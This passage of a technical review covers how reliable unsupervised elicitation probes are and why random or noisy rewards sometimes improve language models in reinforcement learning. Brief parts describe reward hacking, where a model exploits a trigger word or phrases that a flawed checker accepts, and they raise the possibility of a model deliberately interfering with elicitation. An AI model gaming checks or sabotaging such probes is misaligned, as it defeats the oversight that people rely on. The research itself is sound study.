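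The 8-billion-parameter model's answers followed political leaning, so ignorance of whether the statements are true can't fully explain them. Ignorance alone would produce answers unrelated to either truth or political leaning. It may still be part of the explanation, since if the model represents truth weakly, another concept can more easily determine its answers.

The same thing happened with Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method's answers matched the toxicity labels as well as or better than the explicitness labels. Only bootstrapped prompting avoided this problem, though it had not avoided it with political leaning on LIAR. Si and colleagues had found no clear preference between toxicity and features such as gender or length on the same collection, so a concept that dominates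 one alternative may not dominate another.

The prompts in these tests did name the right concept. But the wording affects a probe only through what the model computes after reading it, and it doesn't restrict which direction the search can pick.

### Data that are nearly all of one kind

A user who wants to find malicious code will mostly have harmless code to train on, and in theory CCS should fail on such unbalanced data. In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, the first depended on the final word and the second on truth. If every claim in the training set is wrong, every activation after "Yes" is (5, −1) and every activation after "No" is (−5, 1). CCS subtracts each group's average, so every activation becomes (0, 0), which removes the information about truth along with the final word.

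Canavan and colleagues trained probes on sets of GSM8K solutions ranging from all wrong to all right, then tested whether the probes ranked right solutions above wrong ones. When the training solutions were all right, CCS and the top principal component did much worse than on balanced data, as expected. When the training solutions were all wrong, both did as well as on balanced data or better, which the researchers call surprising but don't explain. One possible reason is that wrong solutions can be wrong to different degrees, so some variation in truth remains after the subtraction, while right solutions are more alike.

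The test with code was closer to a real application. Each example was a sequence of ten commands that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had issued to a computer while doing an administrative task. In some sequences it was also trying to download and run dummy malware. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen malicious one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, although it was trained on labels about the sizes of numbers and not on these sequences. It reached 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model, while CCS could reach 0.75 on balanced data.

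Results were already low when half of the training sequences were safe. In their summary of *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) blame salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences were about the same length, so a method that sorted them by length would do no better than guessing.

Even the low scores may overstate how well the methods detect malice. In the experiment that produced the data, a weaker model sometimes supplied commands in place of GPT-4o mini. At least one such command appears in 58 per cent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could beat guessing by recognising the weaker model's style alone.

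### Questions with no right answer

Some questions have no answer, or none that the model could know, and a good method should give them scores in the middle. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They compared how widely the two sets of scores spread:

$$\text{relative confidence}=\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

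G is the set of mathematics scores, P is the set of political scores, and μ is the average of each set. The measure approaches 1 as the political scores all get closer to the average mathematics score, and it equals one half if the two sets have the same distribution. Every method without golden labels for the task scored below 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, the political scores spread 82 per cent as widely as the mathematics scores if the two averages are equal.

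CCS mainly separated mathematics from politics, which is the most obvious difference in such a mixture but is unrelated to truth. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the mathematics solutions well but marked all the politically liberal opinions as correct. A method that makes labels predictable from one another would be expected to do this, because political leaning sorts opinions consistently. The same step that helps the model settle on one interpretation of a mathematics task also leads it to label opinions confidently, even though they have no correct answer.

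The probe trained on golden labels did much better, but its training data included the political claims with a target of 0.5, which effectively labeled them as questions with no answer.

### Labels from an easier task

Labels from an easy task can identify the right concept without anyone labelling the hard task. For example, someone who can't mark research mathematics could mark a few sums, and those labels could identify the model's concept of correctness if it uses the same one for both. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

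The labels help only if the rival concepts disagree on some of the easy examples. On a sum so easy that nobody gets it wrong, "correct" and "what a hurried marker would accept" give the same label. If every easy example is like this, the earlier bound's d, the fraction of inputs on which the two concepts differ, is zero, and no number of easy labels can separate them.

Early results were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models that had seen easy examples, hard examples or none, and tested them all on hard questions:

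$$\text{supervision gap recovered}=\frac{\text{easy}-\text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard}-\text{unsupervised}}$$

With eight or ten easy examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B recovered between 70 and 100 per cent of the gap on school science, university-level science and mathematics, general knowledge and word problems. On the university-level questions, examples written for 13-to-14-year-olds recovered 74 per cent, and examples written for children of eight or nine recovered 57 per cent. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, regardless of how hard the question is. They doubt that the examples only show the format, because trivially simple examples in the right format led to different scores.

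If labels for hard questions cost twice as much as labels for easy ones, a probe trained on easy questions more often than not did better on hard questions than a probe trained on hard questions with the same budget. On the university-level questions, training on easy questions also did better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer with a finer measure of difficulty. For each of six benchmarks, they used published results from more than 4,000 language models to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability together, a method from school testing. They sorted the questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time and tested it on the others. Gains were mostly confined to groups of similar difficulty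 and shrank as the gap widened, until the model sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning. Results were similar for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, although on GSM8K the Qwen models transferred moderately well and the Llama models hardly at all.

The two studies disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues found that such measures are only weakly related to how hard a question is for a language model, so a group of questions that people call hard may contain many that are easy for a model.

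The models also differed. Hase and colleagues' main results come from a base model, which has a lot to gain from being shown what the task is. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions. Much of the elicitation may have happened during that training, leaving mainly new skills to learn. Easy questions are less likely to teach those. Their groups were also small, with 117 questions on one benchmark and about 76 on another, so some of the losses may come from overfitting.

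Easy labels can lead a truth probe to the wrong direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using simple facts, such as which country a city is in. In some early layers, these probes separated true and false statements almost perfectly but got negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards. The probes had found a direction that fit the easy labels as well as truth would have, but whose meaning reverses when a sentence contains "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

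A different problem arose when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a country scored an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but not along the direction the first probe had found. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic also did worse on two steps, and worse still on three. These results cover linear probes at a single position in the text, and a method that uses the whole model might transfer better.

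### Combining many predictors

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one trains a single probe on both the unsupervised CCS loss for the hard data and the labelled comparisons from the easy task. They hoped the unlabelled data would limit the search to concepts that matter for the hard task, and the easy labels would rule out the wrong ones.

The other remedy, called ensembling, relies on truth being among the salient concepts, even if it isn't the most salient. It computes a weighted sum of the scores from 128 or 256 predictors, which are either random probes or the leading principal components. One version sets the weights by consensus, adding the predictors one at a time and reversing any that disagrees with the running total on more than half of the examples. Another version gives more weight to predictors that do well on the easy task.

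Ensembles of principal components were the only methods to track factual correctness on LIAR when the prompt asked for it. They failed on Civil Comments, and no technique did well on every test. Consensus has a weakness, because if most predictors partly reflect political leaning, the running total will too.

Weighting by the easy task uses more information, but doesn't use it to select a single probe. Picking one of 128 probes, and which end of it means true, takes eight bits, whereas the formula spreads the weight over all of them. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at 0.5, but if the other 127 probes are all at 0.5, it has only 30 per cent of the total weight. A stricter rule would rely more on the easy task, which would be a mistake whenever the best probe on easy examples is the wrong one for hard examples.

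### How many correct labels would exclude a rival

The earlier bound gives the number of labels from the task itself that would be enough. Suppose the model starts out favouring a rival over the target by odds of R to one, and the two concepts disagree on a fraction d of inputs. After n labels with edge γ, the chance that the rival still wins is at most

$$R\left(1-d+d\sqrt{1-4\gamma^2}\right)^n$$

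The table shows how many labels are needed to bring this down to 5 per cent if the labels are 99 per cent accurate, as careful expert labels might be.

| Odds in favour of the rival | Disagree on half of inputs | Disagree on 10% | Disagree on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 36 | 373 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 20 | 119 | 1,232 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 33 | 202 | 2,091 |

Political leaning and factual correctness are unrelated on LIAR, so they give different labels to about half of its statements. Even if Llama favoured political leaning by 1,000 to one, 20 good labels would be enough for an ideal learner to identify factual correctness. If the user labelled only statements on which the two concepts disagree, seven would be enough.

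The last column is the hard case. When 99 per cent of the data are safe, a rule that labels everything safe is wrong on only 1 per cent of inputs, so ruling it out takes hundreds of labels on randomly chosen inputs, even if the model doesn't favour it. The user would do better to search for likely attacks and label those.

Real learners may need more labels than an ideal learner would. The eight contradicting examples in Si and colleagues' prompts would have been ample for an ideal learner, but they only brought the model to an even split between the two concepts. Fine-tuning may make better use of such examples. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that models such as BERT overcame misleading features by generalising from a small number of training examples that contradicted them. When such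 examples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. The labels must also be right where the two concepts disagree, because errors that match the wrong concept strengthen it.

### Why nobody may notice

A user without labels has few ways to discover that a method has found the wrong concept. The method's labels will still be consistent with one another, because political leaning is as coherent a concept as truth. Comparing several methods doesn't help much, because nearly all of them made the same mistake on LIAR. Good results on a benchmark such as GSM8K are weak evidence that a method will work on another task, where a different concept may be more salient.

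A user who suspects that a method has found a particular rival concept can test for it without knowing the correct answers. Political leaning, for example, is easy to label, and if the method's answers match it closely, something is probably wrong. This test doesn't work for a rival concept that nobody has thought of or that people can't detect. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to catch AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice. Nobody could check the results, so a method might appear to work until it failed catastrophically.

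They recommend testing methods on data with the problems that real uses would have, and they list several limits to their own tests. They did not try fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so it is unclear whether those would be less likely to pick up a salient wrong concept. Some of the data were unrealistic, and mixing school mathematics with political opinions made it unusually easy to separate the examples by source. They left some possible remedies untested, such as rebalancing the training data using the model's rough first guesses. They also did not test a model that deliberately interferes with elicitation, which might make a misleading concept look like the truth.

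## Reinforcement learning with random rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model to write its own answers and supervises it with a reward for each one, whereas the methods so far use a model to judge existing answers. Rewards decided by coin toss carry no information about which answers are right. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that they raised one model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Several groups have since argued over what caused the gain from random rewards.

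### How a coin toss can move a model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several responses to a problem, and a program checks each final answer against the known one. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the others in its group. The advantage of response i is

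$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1, −1. GRPO makes every token of a response more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the group has no effect.

Correct rewards therefore have little effect on a weak model at first. A model that is right 2.5 per cent of the time gets all four responses wrong in 90 per cent of groups. Random coin-toss rewards are the same for all four responses in only one group in eight, so they change the model at nearly every step.

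Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that those changes cancel on average. Rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 are as likely as 0, 1, 0, 1, and the two sequences produce exactly opposite updates. But a single training run gets only one sequence of random rewards, so its weights take a random walk. All problems share those weights, so an update on one problem can change how the model approaches the rest.

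A random walk can raise a score, as this invented example shows. A model has two methods for arithmetic, one that is right 80 per cent of the time and one that is right 10 per cent. It uses the worse method with a probability of 52 per cent and the better one with a probability of 48 per cent. Tests often use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, so suppose the model always uses its more probable method when tested and scores 10 per cent. A small drift towards the better method raises the score to 80, while a drift the other way leaves it at 10. If half of all runs drift far enough towards the better method, the average gain is 35 points. If the model instead started with the better method slightly more probable, the same process would lower its score by 35 points on average.

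GRPO also has a clipping term, which limits how far one batch of responses can move the model. It maximises

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_t\min\big\{\rho_{it}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{it},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big\}$$

Here G is the group size, and ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is commonly 0.2. With that value, the objective stops pushing a rewarded token's probability up once it has risen by 20%, and stops pushing an unrewarded token's probability down once it has fallen by 20%.

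Clipping can push a token's probability in one direction even when the rewards are random. Inside the clipping band, upward and downward pushes are equal on average. Below the band only the upward pushes continue, and above it only the downward ones do. Slides on *Spurious Rewards* use the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its band runs from 0.68 to 1.02, and no probability can exceed 1, so this token can fall below its band but cannot rise above it. A token at 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6 and can leave it in either direction. Clipping should therefore make likely tokens more likely.

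### Writing code without running it

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that Alibaba had pretrained heavily on mathematics, gained the 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes out a solution as a program but never runs it. The model did this in 65 per cent of its responses before training and in over 90 per cent after training with uninformative rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose along with code reasoning, according to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an article by a co-author in the newsletter Interconnects.

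On this account, the random rewards supplied noise, and clipping turned that noise into a push towards whatever the model already did most. Choosing between code and prose takes one bit, and Qwen2.5-Math already used the better option more often, so the push helped. The same mechanism should make a model worse if its most common behaviour is a poor one. Shao and colleagues found that uninformative rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the training in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, random rewards eventually lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

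Shao and colleagues also got gains from rewarding wrong answers, but those rewards contain some information, unlike the coin toss, which doesn't depend on the response at all. Rewarding only wrong answers requires the right answer for comparison. A response also has to contain a readable final answer to match any label, so the reward trains the model to use that format.

### How much clipping matters

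In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on random rewards and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped training signal is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changes. In their runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

The calculation is weaker evidence than it appears because it compares sizes but ignores directions. Under random rewards, the large unclipped signal averages to zero, so a small correction that always points the same way could still have a larger total effect over many steps. The experiments also conflict. The slides on *Spurious Rewards* report that removing clipping made results more erratic, with little or no improvement on average.

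Oertell, Zhan and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to the choice of algorithm. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under two methods that lack GRPO's shortcuts, while GRPO and its predecessor PPO sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it considerably. On a toy problem without language, GRPO drifted towards the choices that were more likely at the start, but the plain policy gradient did not.

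Clipping isn't necessary for every gain, though. In one set of runs by Mao and colleagues, each batch produced a single update, so the current and old probabilities matched and clipping never took effect. Five of the 15 random-reward runs with groups of four responses still gained more than ten points. None of the 15 runs with groups of eight did, perhaps because averaging over more responses makes each random step smaller, but a larger exploratory sweep found almost no difference between the two group sizes. Clipping may make gains more dependable for a model like Qwen2.5-Math, but the two research teams that tested this model disagree on whether it does.

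### Test problems the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues argue that the Qwen models' pretraining data included MATH-500. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time and correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. Neither model completed any of LiveMathBench, whose problems are newer than the models.

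They then generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and squares, that no model could have memorised. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five or ten steps, correct rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at best small, unreliable gains, which were even smaller on the longer problems. Rewarding wrong answers made the model collapse.

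These tests show that the model had seen the benchmark, but not that the 21-point gain came from the problems it remembered. Comparing gains on problems the model can complete with gains on problems it can't would help test this. The fresh arithmetic problems also differ from MATH-500 in ways other than being new. Wu and colleagues point out that the model's token probabilities on them were near 0.5, where clipping has little net effect, so the clipping account predicts the same failure. The contamination and code reasoning explanations are also compatible, since a memorised answer is a response that the model already finds likely. If the gain came from memory, the label information came from the benchmark's answer key, through the pretraining text.

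Some of the gain may only have made up for a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that wrapping problems in the official chat format sharply lowered the Qwen base models' accuracy. Training on random rewards brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly back to its score without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly found that several papers reported lower baselines than official or standardised evaluations did.

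Shao and colleagues also report, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that replacing the default prompt with filler text from a typesetting package raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points, with no training. This gain is nearly as large as the one from random rewards, so the model's score under the default prompt was well below what it could already achieve.

### Whether stronger models gain more

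Chen and colleagues reject both clipping and contamination as full explanations and point to the model's starting strength. Suppose that n of the G responses in a group are correct. They define the damage from random rewards as the advantage that correct rewards would have given to the correct responses, minus the advantage those responses actually got. Its average is

$$\mathbb E[\text{damage}]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

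With 16 responses the damage is 4 when eight are correct and 0.94 when 15 are, so a strong model loses less.

The formula is symmetrical, however, so the damage is also 0.94 when only one response is correct. Chen and colleagues separate the two cases by showing that a strong model's damage comes more from unrewarded correct responses than from rewarded wrong ones. But correct rewards would have given the correct responses a total advantage of n(G − n)/G, which equals the damage, so their average advantage under random rewards is zero however strong the model is. The analysis can explain why training disturbs a strong model less, but not why such a model improves.

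The experiments fit the idea loosely. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained further on the output of a reasoning model, rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, then collapsed after about step 150. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved less, although it may also have been trained on the test problems, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B drifted with no clear trend when the training problems were harder. Chen and colleagues present the Llama result as evidence against contamination, but they also report that the model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so the result does not rule it out.

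*Mirage or Method?* finds that results like these depend on how well the model fits the task before training, which it measures by the chance that at least one of several attempts is right.

### The same responses and the same coin tosses

Mao and colleagues tested whether the starting model matters apart from the responses it writes. They used two published checkpoints, or saved copies from training, of OLMo-2 7B. One came from the end of pretraining on mostly web text. The other came after the model had read another 5 billion tokens in mid-training, a stage that uses a curated mixture with more task-focused material.

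Each checkpoint wrote responses to 500 invented school arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on the same responses, with the same coin tosses as rewards, so any difference had to come from the learner. They ran each combination of response writer and learner 16 times and tested it on 200 new problems.

| Responses written by | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run ended at |
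|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint changed much more, even when it learned from the weaker model's responses. This experiment used no clipping, so clipping can't explain the difference.

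The 80 per cent figure comes from the best of the 16 published runs. Six runs ended above 13.5 per cent, one ended there and nine ended below, with a median of 11.5 per cent. Without the best run, the average gain falls from 4.5 points to 0.4. Results were better when the mid-training checkpoint learned from its own responses, with a median gain of 5.5 points. Only one of the six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction for the number of tests. It showed that the mid-training checkpoint changed more than the other model, counting both gains and losses, when both learned from the weaker model's responses.

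The low starting scores may be partly a result of how answers were scored. A base model often answers a problem and then invents another one, and the scoring program could pick up a number from the invented problem. When the researchers scored only the text before the next question, the checkpoint from the end of pretraining started at 41.5 per cent and the mid-training one at 14.5. After training on the weaker model's responses, the mid-training checkpoint averaged 38.4 per cent, still below the other checkpoint's starting score. Part of the effect of random rewards may therefore have been to change how the model ends an answer.

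### Random tokens after a task instruction

The prompt can also specify the task when the reward doesn't. To test how much this matters, Mao and colleagues trained a later mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5 per cent, on problems whose text they had replaced with random tokens. In one version, they kept the instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. In the other, they replaced the whole prompt with random tokens. They still tested the model on real arithmetic problems.

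The best of 32 runs reached 68.5 per cent accuracy with the instruction, while accuracy without it stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent throughout. A model can therefore improve at arithmetic without training on correct answers or even problems. The instruction specifies the task and the format, much as randomly labelled examples in a prompt do.

The instruction made the model's results vary more but did not improve them on average. With the instruction, four runs gained more than ten points and eight fell to 5 per cent or below, and the average was 17.5 per cent, lower than at the start. No run without the instruction gained more than ten points, but that difference could easily be chance. The evidence that the instruction led to larger changes in either direction is strong, since half the runs with it moved more than ten points and none without it did. The random tokens in the two versions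 also came from different filtered vocabularies, so the instruction may not account for all of the difference.

### Three stages of training response

Mao and colleagues propose random-reward training as a way to measure what a model could do with further training. They call this reachability and define it as the highest average performance that any allowed training procedure can produce from a starting model θ₀ within a budget B:

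$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal A}\;\mathbb E_U\big[J(\mathcal A_B(\theta_0;U))\big]$$

𝒜 is a training procedure, U is its random draws, and J is the score on the task. If the allowed procedures never use the correct answers, reachability indicates how much the model can improve without them. The average gain from random rewards is a lower bound on this improvement.

They trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints on the arithmetic problems, with both correct and random rewards, and describe three stages. Early in pretraining the model is "dormant", and even correct rewards hardly help. Later it is "receptive", and at the end of pretraining correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5 per cent, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. In mid-training the model becomes "autodidactic", or self-taught. At the first mid-training checkpoint, random rewards raised accuracy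 by 26.8 points on average, because four of eight runs ended between 59 and 77.5 per cent.

The first two stages are well supported, and they are relevant to the difference between teaching and eliciting. Two checkpoints both scored 3.5 per cent before training, but after training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5 per cent and the best run from the other reached 55 per cent.

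The evidence for the third stage is weaker. Of the 12 mid-training checkpoints tested, the first had the largest gain. The average change at the others ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 20.4, and four got worse. The average gain over all 96 mid-training runs was 3.7 points, calculated from the published scores. Only 15 of those 96 runs ended at 50 per cent or more, though none of the 200 runs from pretraining checkpoints did. All 15 fell below 50 per cent when the researchers required the answer in the requested format, and 11 fell to zero. Mid-training also included material much like the test problems, so the model had recently been trained on the skill.

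Random rewards can also destroy a skill that correct ones have brought out. In a separate experiment, the model received correct rewards for 50 steps, then random ones for 450. Two of the five runs reached 78.5 and 90.5 per cent by step 100 but ended at 1 and 3 per cent.

### What the choice of the best run adds

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. If two training runs use the same random draws and differ only in their answer keys, then at every step both runs get the same problem, write the same response, receive the same random reward and make the same update. They produce identical models, so the rewards can't have conveyed any information from the answer key. Training can still draw on information in the prompts and in the model itself.

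The proof covers one run with fixed settings. Picking the best of several runs uses the answers, and by the earlier limit on model selection, picking the best of 16 can add up to four bits. Of the 96 mid-training runs, 35 scored at least 50 per cent at some scheduled test but only 15 finished at or above that score, so using the scores to choose when to stop would add more bits. The researchers chose their training settings after a sweep of 1,224 runs across 34 configurations, and that choice alone could add up to 5.1 bits.

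Choosing the best of 16 training runs takes at most four bits of label information, and it can raise a model's score a lot. Among the 16 runs that learned from the weaker model's responses, the best scored 80 per cent and the next best 44. By a rough calculation, a user with 15 labelled problems would pick out the best run more than nine times in ten. With those 15 labels and 16 runs on random rewards, the user would have raised the model's score from 13.5 to 80 per cent. This is a real counterpart to the earlier hypothetical case of 1,024 models fine-tuned on coin flips.

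The definition of reachability averages over runs, so the relevant figure is the gain of 4.5 points. Correct rewards did far better, and for most mid-training checkpoints all four runs that used them ended above 95 per cent without any selection.

### Rewards for the model's own confidence

Other researchers reward a model for being confident. Agarwal and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, both of whom Chen and colleagues discuss, train a model directly to lower its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible outputs. Both groups report substantial gains without training on any correct answers. Wu and colleagues add that such methods have greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, occasionally matching or beating supervised training, but don't transfer to Llama or OLMo.

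A confidence reward, like a random one, contains no label information, and the proof about swapping the answer key applies to it too. Unlike a random reward, it favours the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one problem 45 per cent of the time and its most common wrong answer 30 per cent, and on another problem these figures are reversed. Rewarding agreement with its most common answer makes the model more likely to give the right answer on the first problem and the wrong answer on the second. Confidence rewards therefore rely more directly on the pretrained prior, and like self-labelling, they should help only where the model's most common answer is usually right.

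Chen and colleagues found evidence for this limit, as training on harder problems could make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Clipping makes a model's outputs less varied, so they also tested whether random rewards work by raising confidence. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) attributes this loss of variety to the upper clipping limit and the opposite effect to the lower one. In Chen and colleagues' runs, entropy, which measures how varied the outputs are, fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, so greater confidence can't be the general reason random rewards help.

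### Rewards slightly better than a coin toss

Few users would choose to train on coin tosses, but many have a checker that makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. If a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻, and its errors are otherwise random, the training signal shrinks by the factor

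$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

When the reward is a coin toss, correct and incorrect answers both receive it with probability 1/2, so J is 0. If the reward is accurate with probability 1/2 + γ on both correct and incorrect answers, J is 2γ.

A model can learn even when J is small. In one study, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. By the earlier arithmetic, a label with this accuracy carries at most 0.029 bits, but training uses a great many rewards. When the researchers reversed half the rewards, the model learned nothing. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed, so J doesn't predict the outcome for every model.

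Systematic errors do more harm than random ones, as they do with labels. In a controlled arithmetic task, researchers made the checker accept any response containing a trigger, the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a sound checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. In another study, the checker was a language model that tended to approve responses opening with certain phrases. After training, 94 per cent of the outputs were just "Thought Process:".

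Reinforcement learning carries a risk that training on a fixed set of labels doesn't, because the model generates the responses that the checker grades. Training can make responses that the checker wrongly approves more common, so a checker that is almost always right about the model's first responses can be wrong about nearly all of its later ones.
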